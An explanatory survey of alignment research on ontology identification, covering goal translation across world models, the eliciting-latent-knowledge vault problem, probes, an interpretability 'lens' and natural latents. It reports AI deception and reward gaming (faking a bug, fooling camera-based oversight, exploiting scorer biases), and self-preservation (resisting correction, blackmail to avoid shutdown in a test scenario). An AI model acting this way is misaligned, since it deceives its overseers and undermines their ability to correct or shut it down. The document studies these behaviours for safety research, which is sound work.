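An agent that is unsure could ask its programmers, but it would first have to find them in its new model. If it identified programmers as objects made of carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, it can no longer identify them or the diamonds. A commenter on Arbital's page replies that an agent would learn what a programmer is from its perceptions, and could do so again under a new theory. The commenter thinks the whole problem arises only because the diamond example leads people to write a definition directly into a model. This is a good objection to handwritten definitions, but a less convincing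 reason to dismiss the problem, because an agent that learns from examples must still decide which concept they illustrate.

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) proposes letting the agent learn its own concept of a diamond, then training it to keep using that concept. A neural network first learns about the world from a large dataset that includes plenty about diamonds. Its trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching other objects. Each reward strengthens the decisions that relied on the diamond concept, so newer and stranger concepts have little chance to replace it. Once the agent understands its own training, it should try to protect the concept, because losing it would lead to fewer diamonds.

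The essay presents this as a plausible story, without experimental support. It also aims for an agent that makes many diamonds rather than as many as possible, because its author considers a true maximiser extremely hard to build. The rewards could just as well strengthen things that accompany diamonds in training, such as glitter or the satisfaction of solving a maze. The essay lists ontological change among its open questions. If an agent that thinks it is a single robot learns that it is running on servers spread over many places, it is unclear what "being near a diamond" would then mean to it.

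### Easy and hard changes of model

In his University of Tartu master's thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that people have treated several problems of very different difficulty as one. Many of his cases involve *granularity*, how finely a model divides things into parts.

A goal is easiest to carry over to a new model when there is a *bridge law*, a rule that connects a term in one theory to a term in another. For example, physicists can identify heat with the motion of molecules, so a goal about heat carries over directly. If carbon atoms are simply nuclei with six protons and their electrons, the diamond maximiser needs only that rule to keep its goal.

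Keeping a goal fixed is harder when many different arrangements of parts can produce the same thing. Different combinations of genes can give someone blue eyes, and a human and a chimpanzee can both be in pain although their brains differ. De Blanc's map can handle this in principle, since it can assign any number of new states to one old state, but the agent has to know which states belong together. Pärnpuu points out that an agent that had found only one gene combination for blue eyes wouldn't realise it was missing the others.

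Pärnpuu thinks the hardest changes of granularity are between theories whose concepts have no logical connection. He follows the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who argued that Einstein's theory replaced Newton's concepts rather than refining them. Pärnpuu concludes that an agent would need to understand both theories, and that neither logic nor more data would be enough.

For many goals, changing theories is probably less of a problem than the difference in their concepts suggests. At 30 metres per second, Newtonian mechanics and special relativity disagree about a car's momentum by only about five parts in a million billion. An agent told to keep cars below a certain momentum could switch from one theory to the other without anyone noticing. The difficulty depends both on the theories and on whether the goal concerns cases where they disagree.

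Other changes extend what the model covers without changing its level of detail. Suppose an agent drives people to work to increase economic growth, and then learns astronomy. Its effect is close to zero relative to the whole universe, so it may lose its reason to drive people. In this case, the agent should ignore the extra context. But a language program that has processed only letters, and then learns about punctuation, should use what it has learned, because "You know what this is" and "You know what, this is…" mean different things.

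Pärnpuu suggests that an agent could simulate its success under the old and new models and keep whichever model does better. As he acknowledges, a measure of success that has gone wrong may still produce numbers, so the test can't show that the measure is still correct after the model changes.

Some concepts turn out to refer to nothing. In one of his examples, medieval engineers believe that witches cause disease, so they build a machine to eliminate witches and judge it by how much disease remains. When the machine learns about bacteria, no bridge law connects them to witches. The engineers would presumably want it to fight bacteria instead, but only because they had the further aim of reducing disease.

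*which values are stable under ontology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a similar argument about faith in God. A person who values faith for its own sake will refuse to change her mind. If she valued something that comes with faith, such as a sense of purpose, she can pursue that directly. Or she may have valued an accurate picture of the world and believed that God was part of it. A person can usefully ask herself which of these is true, but an agent given only a utility function for the old model has no record of why its designers valued what they did.

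### What structure leaves undecided

De Blanc's criterion picked a sensible map for a goal at the end of a corridor, but the same map could be wrong for a different goal. Suppose the agent's goal had been to stand on the third of the four squares. The translated utility would be 1 for the fourth square of the new corridor and about 0.5 for the third. The old third square was both third from the left and second from the right, but these are different squares in the longer corridor. If the designers wanted the agent beside a door at the third square from the left, it will now go to the wrong square, because neither model includes the door.

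Sometimes the criterion doesn't settle which map to use. In another invented example, two covered dishes sit on a turntable, one holding a diamond and the other a piece of glass. The agent can wait or turn the table, but it can't see under the covers. Its old model has two states, "diamond in front" and "glass in front", and the agent's goal is to have the diamond in front. Its new model has the states "denser stone in front" and "lighter stone in front", and gives a 90 per cent probability that the denser stone is in front.

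In both models, turning the table swaps the two states, waiting leaves them unchanged, and the sensors give the same reading in both states. Matching the diamond with either the denser or the lighter stone therefore gives zero disagreement. An agent that matches it with the denser stone waits and has a 90 per cent chance of success, but if it chooses the lighter stone, it turns the table and its real chance falls to 10 per cent. Anyone who knows that diamond is denser than glass can pick the correct match, but neither model's structure includes that fact.

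Even complete knowledge of the facts may not settle what a goal covers. When the diamond maximiser learns about neutrons, it finds that carbon-14 atoms have two more of them than ordinary carbon atoms but form the same bonds. Arbital compares deciding whether carbon-14 counts as carbon to deciding whether a chimpanzee counts as a person. People can know exactly which mental abilities a chimpanzee has and still have to decide how much to care about it. De Blanc's procedure would probably treat both kinds of carbon alike, since the old model had only one. That is a reasonable default, but the old model contains no evidence that its designers would have agreed.

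Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* defends such a default as a choice about values. In its example, people value warmth for its own sake and then discover that heat is only moving particles. They could conclude that warmth doesn't exist and stop caring about it, or they could value the moving particles as they used to value warmth. Both responses are consistent, so consistency is no reason to prefer one over the other. The article recommends the second. If something people value turns out to be made of parts, they should by default value those parts, arranged that way, as much as they valued the whole.

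The default is less clear if the old concept splits. Suppose those people had also counted the heat of chilli peppers as warmth. They might go on valuing both kinds, or decide that they had cared only about fireplaces, so someone has to ask them.

### Goals that a new model can't express, and goals that accept correction

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats a reward function as a kind of notation whose meaning is a preference between ways of behaving. Two reward functions can therefore assign different numbers and still mean the same thing. On this view, a good translation of a goal into a new model of the world preserves the user's ranking of the agent's possible behaviours, and the numbers matter only as a way of producing that ranking.

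Abel and Ho review a result that has consequences for changes in an agent's model, though they don't discuss such changes. A *Markov* reward depends only on the current situation, not on the history that led to it. In any finite environment of the standard kind, there is some way to divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no Markov reward can express.

For example, suppose a robot alternates between two rooms and sets the lamp in each to red or blue. Its owner doesn't mind which colour it uses as long as the lamps match. Write V(red, blue) for the total reward of always choosing red in the first room and blue in the second. If the reward depends only on the room and the colour chosen there, then

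V(red, red) + V(blue, blue) = V(red, blue) + V(blue, red),

because each choice contributes the same amount to both sides. So the two matching policies can't both score higher than the two mismatched ones. If the robot's model also records the last colour it used, the problem disappears, since the reward can depend on whether the colours match. It follows that a new model can make a goal impossible to express by dropping a variable like this one, even if the new model is better at predicting everything else. In that case, no map between states will save the goal, and the designers have to put the missing variable back.

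Instead of translating the goal automatically, people could rewrite it each time the model changes, but the agent would have to let them. Soares warns that a system that chooses the action it rates highest may remove the mechanism that corrects its values if it predicts that the correction will lead to outcomes it currently rates lower. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses this by constructing goals that lead the agent to accept updates. Its formal account uses an altered version of the environment in which the agent keeps its goal even when its developer sends a change through a designated channel. An agent that judged its actions by that altered version would expect no benefit from blocking the change.

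Such an agent would give people a chance to repair its goal, but they would have to notice that it needed repair and know how the new model represents what they care about. Pärnpuu reports a classification of ontological crises in which the researcher Stuart Armstrong rates how dangerous each outcome would be. Armstrong rates a thoroughly scrambled utility function as less dangerous than one with a lot of noise added, because people are more likely to notice that something has changed.

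## Reading what a learned model knows: the diamond vault problem

People who want to repair an agent's goal first have to find what they care about in the agent's current model. If a neural network learned that model from data, nobody decided what each of its internal numbers would stand for. In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train such a network to report what it has worked out, even when people can't check the answer. They illustrate the problem with an AI system that, unlike the diamond maximiser, only has to keep one diamond in its vault.

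### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

The vault is a building full of sensors and machinery that can stop sophisticated thieves. Its owner can watch a camera but can't operate the machinery well enough, so an AI system does it. The main part of the system is a *predictor*, which takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of the predicted footage by how good it looks, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches for actions that lead to highly rated footage.

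The footage is therefore a surrogate feature for the diamond's safety. The search may find a plan that stops the thief, but it may also find one that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera. Many plans are too complicated for the owner to follow, so she can't rule this out by studying them. Adding cameras that watch one another would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on this because a capable enough system might fool every camera. They also think it would be dangerous if people had to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI system.

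Christiano and colleagues would rather use the fact that the predictor has to get the footage right. Suppose it predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because a thief will hang a picture in front of the lens. Something in its computation must then reflect the picture, or it couldn't predict the footage so accurately. This information about the picture is the predictor's *latent knowledge*. The researchers don't define "knowledge" formally, but they consider it strong evidence of knowledge if some internal quantity reliably correlates with the tampering and improves the predictions because of that correlation.

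To extract this knowledge, they add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter answers truthfully, the owner can reject any plan for which the answer is no, without understanding how the theft would work.

### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use cases that people can judge. A weak AI system operates the vault, so every plan is simple and any tampering is clumsy. People look at the footage and the actions and answer the questions, and training adjusts the reporter to match their answers. The designers hope the reporter will still answer correctly when the plans are too complicated for people to judge.

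Christiano and colleagues show how this could fail by imagining that the owner and the predictor both reason with *Bayes nets*, networks of variables linked by probabilities. The owner's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a thief's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space.

Training could produce a reporter called the *direct translator*, which searches the predictor's variables for the points where there is diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault. It could also produce a *human simulator*, which uses only the predicted footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

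In symbols, let z be the predictor's internal state, v the footage and a the actions. Training compares the reporter's answer with the person's answer, H(v, a). The simulator computes H(v, a) itself, so it always matches. The translator computes a different function, T(z), which gives the true answer as long as the predictor is right. It matches H(v, a) whenever the person is right too, and the designers deliberately chose training cases that people get right. Both reporters therefore make no errors in training, as these invented cases illustrate:

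| Case | Person's answer: is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| *In training* | | | |
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief hangs a crooked picture over the lens | No | No | No |
| *After training* | | | |
| A thief hangs a perfect picture over the lens | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

If the system then searches for plans that make the simulator say yes, it will again look for ways to fool people.

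Mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse. If the picture misleads a person during training, the simulator matches their wrong answer and the translator doesn't, so training favours the simulator. Lang and Forré's robot had a similar incentive to crush balls quietly. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, since the problem remains even with perfect answers.

They acknowledge that a real network would be much messier than a Bayes net. But they want a training method that works however the predictor reasons, so they reject a method as soon as they can describe a plausible case in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore show only that a method could fail, not that it usually would, and ordinary training might well produce the translator.

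### Getting labels from someone who knows more

The simulator succeeds in training because the answers come from people who know only what the footage and actions reveal. One remedy is to get the answers from someone who knows more. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then say what she really did.

Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, checks them and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong, while the translator gets it right.

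Christiano and colleagues respond with a better simulator that imitates a person who patiently checks all 100 weaknesses. It detects everything the operator does, because an observer could have followed her plan if she had explained it. It would miss an attack that relied on physics nobody knows, but no human operator could put such an attack in the training data.

People could try to close this gap by learning more about the world, with AI assistants to speed up the science. Christiano and colleagues assume, generously, that these assistants are honest and work well. Even so, training a network to acquire knowledge may take far fewer resources than explaining that knowledge. For instance, a system that predicts how proteins fold could take far fewer resources to train than one that also explains why they fold that way. With similar resources, the predictor might still contain information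 that the assisted people lack.

The most ambitious version of the remedy is *imitative generalisation*, which searches directly for the change to people's understanding of the world that would best help them predict the footage. Someone who adopted this new understanding would then operate the vault and answer the questions.

The counterexample is that the best picture may not include the concept of a diamond. Christiano and colleagues hope the search would add new details, such as the behaviour of transistors, and keep the concepts "diamond" and "robber", but it selects only for good predictions, so it could discard both. A person with the new picture could then predict every frame of the footage and still not know whether the diamond was there.

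Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching the predictor's variables to people's concepts *ontology identification*. De Blanc faced a similar problem, but his two models were small enough to write out as matrices. A learned model could differ from people's models in stranger ways than having smaller parts. For instance, it might predict events from principles about whole societies without representing what any individual wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches that people wouldn't recognise as abstractions.

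They still think people might find the match. Suppose aliens gave us the code of a simulation that contains our universe. Discovering its rules ourselves could have taken tens of thousands of years, but finding ourselves in the running simulation might take only a few, and the right match might be obvious once we saw it. But they can't yet describe how people would recognise the right match in an arbitrary model. A search for a match that only gives convincing answers could find the human simulator again.

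### Making the simulator more expensive

Another remedy keeps the same answers but penalises complexity during training. This should favour the translator, because it needs only to locate a few concepts in the predictor, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people see the world.

This works if the predictor is simple. For example, the simulator might take a million lines of code and the translator 50,000 (both figures are invented). The simulator's length depends only on how people think, but the translator gets longer as the predictor's concepts get further from human ones. If the predictor describes the world as fields, the translator may have to build atoms out of fields, molecules out of atoms and a diamond out of molecules. If that takes two million lines, the penalty will select the simulator.

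A penalty on computation time is more promising. The translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached, while the simulator has to draw its own from the footage. But this helps only if the simulator's reasoning takes a lot of computation on the training cases. An encrypted message would be hard for the simulator to read, for example, but the translator couldn't read it either, so the penalty wouldn't favor the translator. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample much less discouraging than their earlier ones, because they can't rule out a cleverly chosen dataset on which the translator would be clearly faster.

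The designers could also penalise a reporter for relying on quantities that the predictor computes late. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, steals the diamond and leaves, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the screen will rip, because that determines what people will believe.

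But sometimes what people will believe is settled before what will actually happen. For example, a thief might first tamper with the camera perfectly, then steal the diamond only if nobody can detect it. Once she has tampered with the camera, people will certainly think the diamond is safe, but whether she will take it is still uncertain. A reporter that answers as soon as it has settled either question can say yes at this point, so it receives a smaller penalty than an honest reporter.

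Christiano estimated that there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a solution to the worst case exists. The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for new methods, received 197 proposals, and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions. Its follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, describes the aim as distinguishing cases where the model predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault from cases where it predicts that the diamond will only appear to stay.

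### Would a general solution prove too much?

The essay *implications of automated ontology identification* argues that if someone found a reliable method, the consequences would be hard to believe.

It considers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, over a set of cases C. Within C is an "easy set" E of cases that people can recognise and answer perfectly. The method receives people's answers for cases in E, along with a predictor whose internal computation contains what is needed to go further. It must return a reporter that meets two conditions:

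- *Safety*: the reporter never says yes when the true answer is no, although it may say no when the true answer is yes.
- *Generalisation*: the reporter says yes to at least one case outside E.

Both conditions look modest, since a reporter that never said yes would be useless and one that said yes wrongly would be dangerous. But together they allow the method to be its own teacher. Let B₀ be the easy cases where the answer is yes, and let B₁ be the cases where the new reporter says yes. Every answer in both sets is correct, so

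B′ = B₀ ∪ B₁

is a larger set of correct answers. The designers can add these to the training data, train another predictor and run the method again. If they can always find a suitable predictor, the process can stop only when the easy set has grown to include all of C. A limited set of answers would then have settled every case.

Some of those cases may be very unfamiliar. When people meet something new, they often have to decide, based on their goals, how to extend a concept to it. Replying to a comment, one of the essay's authors imagines robotic surgery that turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs would work perfectly, but it couldn't digest any food on Earth and would starve. Mirroring a diamond would do no harm that anyone cares about. A reporter that extended "healthy" and "in the vault" correctly to these cases would seem to need information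 about people's values, but its training data contained only answers to factual questions. The essay raises the question of where that information could have come from, but doesn't claim a formal proof of impossibility.

One of several possible objections to this argument is that the process might continue forever without covering C. In the comments on *implications of automated ontology identification*, one reader imagines a method for deciding whether an essay in Hungarian is about astrology. In each round, the method learns to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay, so it adds new cases but no interesting ones. One author replies that the argument may indeed need a stronger condition, such as solving a fixed share of the remaining cases each round. If each round solved half of them, less than 0.1 per cent would remain after ten rounds.

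The argument also requires the safety condition to hold without exception. If each round independently had a 99 per cent chance of adding only correct answers, the chance of 100 rounds without a mistake would be about 37 per cent. Another reader points out that confidence could fall as the reporter moves further from its original data, which would remove the paradox.

The most important reply is that the translation doesn't have to cover borderline cases. Christiano and colleagues consider only "narrow" questions with a clear answer, such as whether someone has taken the diamond out of the room. They don't require an answer if a plan grinds the diamond to dust and leaves the dust in the vault. A reporter could label such cases ambiguous, and the owner could choose only plans for which it gives a clear yes. If C excludes ambiguous cases, a method that eventually answers everything in C doesn't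 need a rule for extending a concept.

The essay anticipates this reply and objects that a reporter would need to understand people's values to know when to stop. Turning a dog around is harmless but mirroring it is fatal, and nothing about the geometry explains the difference. This difficulty is real but smaller than the original one, because if a reporter calls too many cases ambiguous, the owner only loses some good plans. It still can't call everything unfamiliar ambiguous, or it would give no answer about the clever thefts it is meant to detect.

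The dog example also illustrates a missing question better than a bad translation. The author who proposed it concedes that asking "Will the dog be able to eat food from Earth?" would reveal the problem. A narrow reporter could answer that question honestly, but somebody would have to think to ask it.

### From early probes to a model that always says yes

Researchers can't yet test these ideas on a superhuman vault, but they can test whether a language model's internal state contains answers that its output doesn't give. The standard tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a network's internal numbers. A probe is a simple reporter and has the same ambiguity. If people label all its training statements, "true" and "what people believe" may fit the labels equally well.

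*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) summarises several reports from 2022 to 2024 that models' internal states seemed to contain knowledge their answers did not reveal. Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to detect false statements from a model's internal state, Burns and colleagues found directions that tracked truth without using labels, and Marks and Tegmark mapped how models arrange true and false statements. In 2025, Gekhman and colleagues measured a 40 per cent relative gap between the factual knowledge revealed by a model's internal states and that revealed by its visible output probabilities. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes generalise reasonably well from limited supervision, and suggests them as a promising approach to eliciting latent knowledge.

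Villuri and colleagues tested how much of this knowledge was really hidden. They took 600 logic problems, made from 30 logical structures in 20 topics each, and gave each problem one conclusion that follows from its premises and one that doesn't. The two conclusions differ by a single edit, such as adding "not". They asked a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, whether each of the 1,200 conclusions followed. Its answer was yes every time, so half its answers were correct.

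A probe on the model's internal state did far better. Villuri and colleagues trained it on 29 of the 30 structures, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each structure. The probe had a 0.964 probability of ranking a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

They then looked at the *margin*, the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" just before it answers. The model outputs "yes" whenever the margin is above zero. If valid conclusions had margins of about 4 and invalid ones about 2, for example, it would output "yes" for all of them, but the margins would still rank every valid conclusion above every invalid one. The actual results were roughly like this. The margin alone scored 0.887, and moving the threshold from zero to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Most of the "hidden" knowledge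 was therefore already in the output scores.

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Margin's ranking score | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe's ranking score | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Correct answers with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

(The largest model did worse than the middle one partly because 113 of its replies contained neither "yes" nor "no".)

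The middle model answered 82 of the 1,200 questions wrongly, but a probe trained on other structures still gave the right answer to 63 per cent of those. An owner who relied on the probe would catch many of the model's errors, but she would miss more than a third and wouldn't know which ones.

On the smallest model, the probe transferred well to new logical structures, but its score depended on the kind of error in the false conclusion. It scored 0.994 on simple negations but only about 0.8 when the false conclusion swapped one person or thing for another. Some of its success also came from detecting conclusions that sounded implausible, since a probe still scored 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises.

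A different task closed this loophole. In it, an ant follows directions on a grid, and the model has to determine whether a stated final position is correct. The false positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so none looked less plausible than the rest. The probe scored 0.704 on paths of two or three moves, but only 0.581 on longer paths, which the model couldn't follow. This suggests that the probe wasn't supplying knowledge that the model lacked.

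When models wrote their own conclusions in one test, ten simple features of the visible text, including its length and format, predicted correctness better than the internal state did (0.947 against 0.818 on one measure). This result undermines earlier work the most. The models' wrong answers were often fragments, which people can recognize without a probe.

Villuri and colleagues knew every right answer because they had planted the errors in the conclusions, but they didn't introduce the model's habit of saying yes. They found nearly the same habit in a version of the model not yet trained to follow instructions. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) also looks for a gap that experimenters didn't create, between what a model has learned and what it says. It trains truthfulness probes on Chinese language models, in which censorship may cause such a gap.

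Neither design tests a concept that people lack. "Follows from the premises" is a familiar idea, and a careful person could have labelled every example correctly. A probe that had learned what such a person would conclude would have scored as well as one that had learned which conclusions are valid, so the experiment can't distinguish a translator from a simulator.

### Reading words from inside a model

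The human simulator is a danger because the reporter is trained on people's answers, so a method that doesn't need those answers would be attractive. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents one, called the *Jacobian lens*. It lists the words that a model's internal state disposes the model to say, now or later.

A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, h. The model's final version of this list determines its next word. Gurnee and colleagues measure how a small change to h at layer ℓ changes the final version, and average the result over a thousand ordinary texts:

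J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ].

The average also covers later positions in each text, because the model may use a concept now and output a word for it only later. Multiplying the current h by J_ℓ estimates h's effect on the final list, and the model's usual last step turns that estimate into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Averaging over many texts picks out what the model is generally disposed to output, rather than what happens to matter in one sentence.

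To test whether these words reflect what the model uses, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the model answered. When they replaced the soccer direction in the model's internal state with the rugby direction, its answer changed to "rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time.

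They also split the model's fuller representation of each concept into the part the lens can express and the rest. Swapping only the first part worked 59 per cent of the time, while swapping the rest worked 5 per cent of the time, even though the rest made up about 93 per cent of the representation. So the lens seems to find the small part of a concept's representation that the model can report.

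The lens has also revealed things missing from a model's output. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" as it began to add the bug, before its text mentioned any deception. The vault's owner wants a similar internal sign that something isn't what it seems.

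In another test, Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant who learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", along with "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then suppressed the directions for words that suggest a test. The share of runs in which the model said the situation was a test fell from 71 per cent to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The words on the lens therefore corresponded to something that affected the model's behaviour.

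No one knows how often the lens would catch such a case. Nobody planted the deception in the production models, which makes the examples more realistic, but the researchers had to judge from the transcripts what each model was really doing, so the examples don't provide an error rate. The researchers did plant a known behavior in two other models. One had learned to exploit the biases of the systems that scored it, and the lens showed "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". The researchers knew what to look for in these two models, unlike an owner who suspects nothing.

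The lens can also miss knowledge that a model is using. When Gurnee and colleagues had a model predict the next word of a story set in the past, it predicted one that fitted the past tense, but "past" appeared on the lens only when they asked when the story took place. Anthropic, which developed the models, notes that they still produce fluent text and recall simple facts when researchers block the states that the lens reads. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised bad behaviour might bypass those states too. If a vault's predictor handled camera tampering as automatically as a language model handles tense, the lens might show nothing unusual.

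These experiments involve only concepts that people already have. The basic lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to longer phrases, but the output is still human language. If a predictor tracked everything in the vault by some property that people have never named, the lens might show the nearest words, such as "stone" or "bright", and people would still have to work out whether that property meant that the diamond was there.

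## Variables that two different models must share

An owner who can't read her vault's predictor would like to know whether its model contains anything that corresponds to "diamond" before she starts searching for it. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that such a counterpart must exist under a certain condition. They consider two models that make the same predictions but may use completely different latent variables, and ask when one model's latent variable must be a function of the other's. De Blanc found his maps by comparing two models state by state, but this result also applies to a model that nobody has looked inside.

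### Two conditions on a latent variable

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and someone who doesn't know this flips it 1,000 times. She can estimate the coin's bias from either half of the flips with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 0.022, so the two estimates will be nearly the same. Before she knows the bias, 300 heads in the first half are a good reason to expect about 300 in the second, but once she knows it, she can't use the first half to predict the second any better.

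Wentworth and Lorell turn these two properties into conditions on a latent variable Λ and two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂:

- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: either set of observations is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Mediation means that Λ includes everything the two sets of observations have in common, and redundancy means that it includes nothing else. Many variables meet only one condition:

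| Variable | Makes the halves independent? | Recoverable from either half? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record of the first 500 flips | Yes | No |
| Whether the coin favours heads | No | Almost always |
| The coin's bias | Yes | Approximately |

The complete record makes the halves trivially independent, because someone who has it learns nothing from seeing the first half again. Knowing only that the coin favours heads isn't enough to make them independent, because 450 heads in the first half would still suggest a higher count in the second than 260 would.

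The bias can only be recovered approximately from a finite number of flips. Rounding it to the nearest tenth helps, since either half of the flips of a 60 per cent coin then gives the right answer about 98 per cent of the time. But the rounded bias no longer makes the halves fully independent, because both also contain information about whether the exact bias is nearer 0.57 or 0.63. The compromise is much smaller if the coin can only be one of two types, say 60 per cent heads or 40 per cent heads, because either half then identifies the type with an error rate of a few in a million.

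Wentworth and Lorell's physical example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Measuring any moderately large chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and distant chunks are roughly independent given the temperature. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, extends the idea to everyday categories. A person can learn the general properties of dogs from one group of dogs and apply them to another, so a summary of those properties would be a natural latent between individual dogs.

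Often no exact natural latent exists. Suppose two weather stations each report rain or no rain, and agree on 80 per cent of days. All four combinations of reports occur, so neither report determines the other. Only a constant meets the redundancy condition, but it leaves the reports dependent. Nearly all the interesting cases are therefore approximate.

### The theorem and its proof

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. They assume that:

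- Alice and Bob agree on how to divide some observations into X₁ and X₂.
- Both models give the same probabilities for those observations.
- Each agent's latent variable satisfies mediation.

Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

Let A be Alice's latent and B be Bob's. If A is natural, then A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Bob gives the same probabilities to the observations, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal in his model too. Given any value of B, mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Suppose f₁(X₁) is "yes" with probability q given that value of B. Then the chance that f₁(X₁) is "yes" while f₂(X₂) is something else is q(1 − q). Since the two are always equal, this chance is zero, and q must be 0 or 1. Each value of B therefore allows only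 one value of A, so A is a function of B.

For the other direction, we assume that Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use. Bob could use X₁ itself, as the example of the complete record of the first 500 flips showed. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂, so it satisfies redundancy.

The second half of the theorem means only that non-natural variables aren't guaranteed to have counterparts in another model. They may still have counterparts in a particular model, and two people with similar brains and upbringings probably share many such variables. But Alice can't count on Bob sharing one of hers without knowing more about him.

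Any latent that satisfies mediation determines the natural latent, so the natural latent is the smallest variable that makes the observations independent. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents over the same observations, each latent determines the other, so the two differ only in how they are labelled.

### When the two models predict different things

The most demanding assumption is that both models make the same predictions. Suppose someone swaps the coin halfway through, and only Bob notices. After seeing 300 heads in the first half, Alice expects about 300 in the second, but Bob doesn't. Bob's model has a separate bias for each coin, so nothing in it corresponds to "the bias of the coin", the single bias in Alice's model.

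The vault example has the same difficulty, because the predictor can foresee thefts that the vault's owner can't, so their predictions sometimes differ. If X₁ and X₂ are the footage from two cameras, and a thief can fool both, then the variable that either camera reveals is whether a diamond *appears* to be there. The theorem may guarantee a counterpart for that variable, but the owner wants to know whether the diamond is actually there.

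Wentworth and Lorell require the two models to agree only about X₁ and X₂, so the models can disagree about the rest of the world. This gives some hope that concepts from old scientific theories carry over to later ones. Where Newton's theory of gravity predicted two parts of the world correctly, a later theory that also explains how those parts are related must determine any natural latent that Newton's theory had over them.

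Even when the theorem applies, it proves only that a translation exists. It provides no way to find the translation or to predict its length. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people would still have to match words to variables, which is hard. Christiano and colleagues' question of how to train a reporter that uses the right translation therefore remains open.

### How errors add up

Real latents meet the conditions only roughly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure uncertainty in *bits*, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. For two sets of observations,

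H(A | B) ≤ ε_med + 2 · ε_red.

H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains for someone who knows Bob's. The mediation error ε_med is how far the observations are from independence given Bob's latent, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The redundancy error ε_red is the uncertainty about Alice's latent that may remain after seeing only X₁ or only X₂.

In their worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The two batches usually have the same majority, and someone who has seen only one batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins close to fair. The flips are exactly independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero and, by the theorem,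 the bias determines Carol's majority to within about 0.12 bits.

That bound limits an average. It is useful for Carol, whose question starts with a full bit of uncertainty, but it would be useless for rare events such as theft, which a vault's owner cares about most. If a thief takes the diamond one time in 1,000, the total uncertainty about whether it is still there is only about 0.011 bits. A bound of 0.12 bits would then permit a model whose latent variables contained no information about theft.

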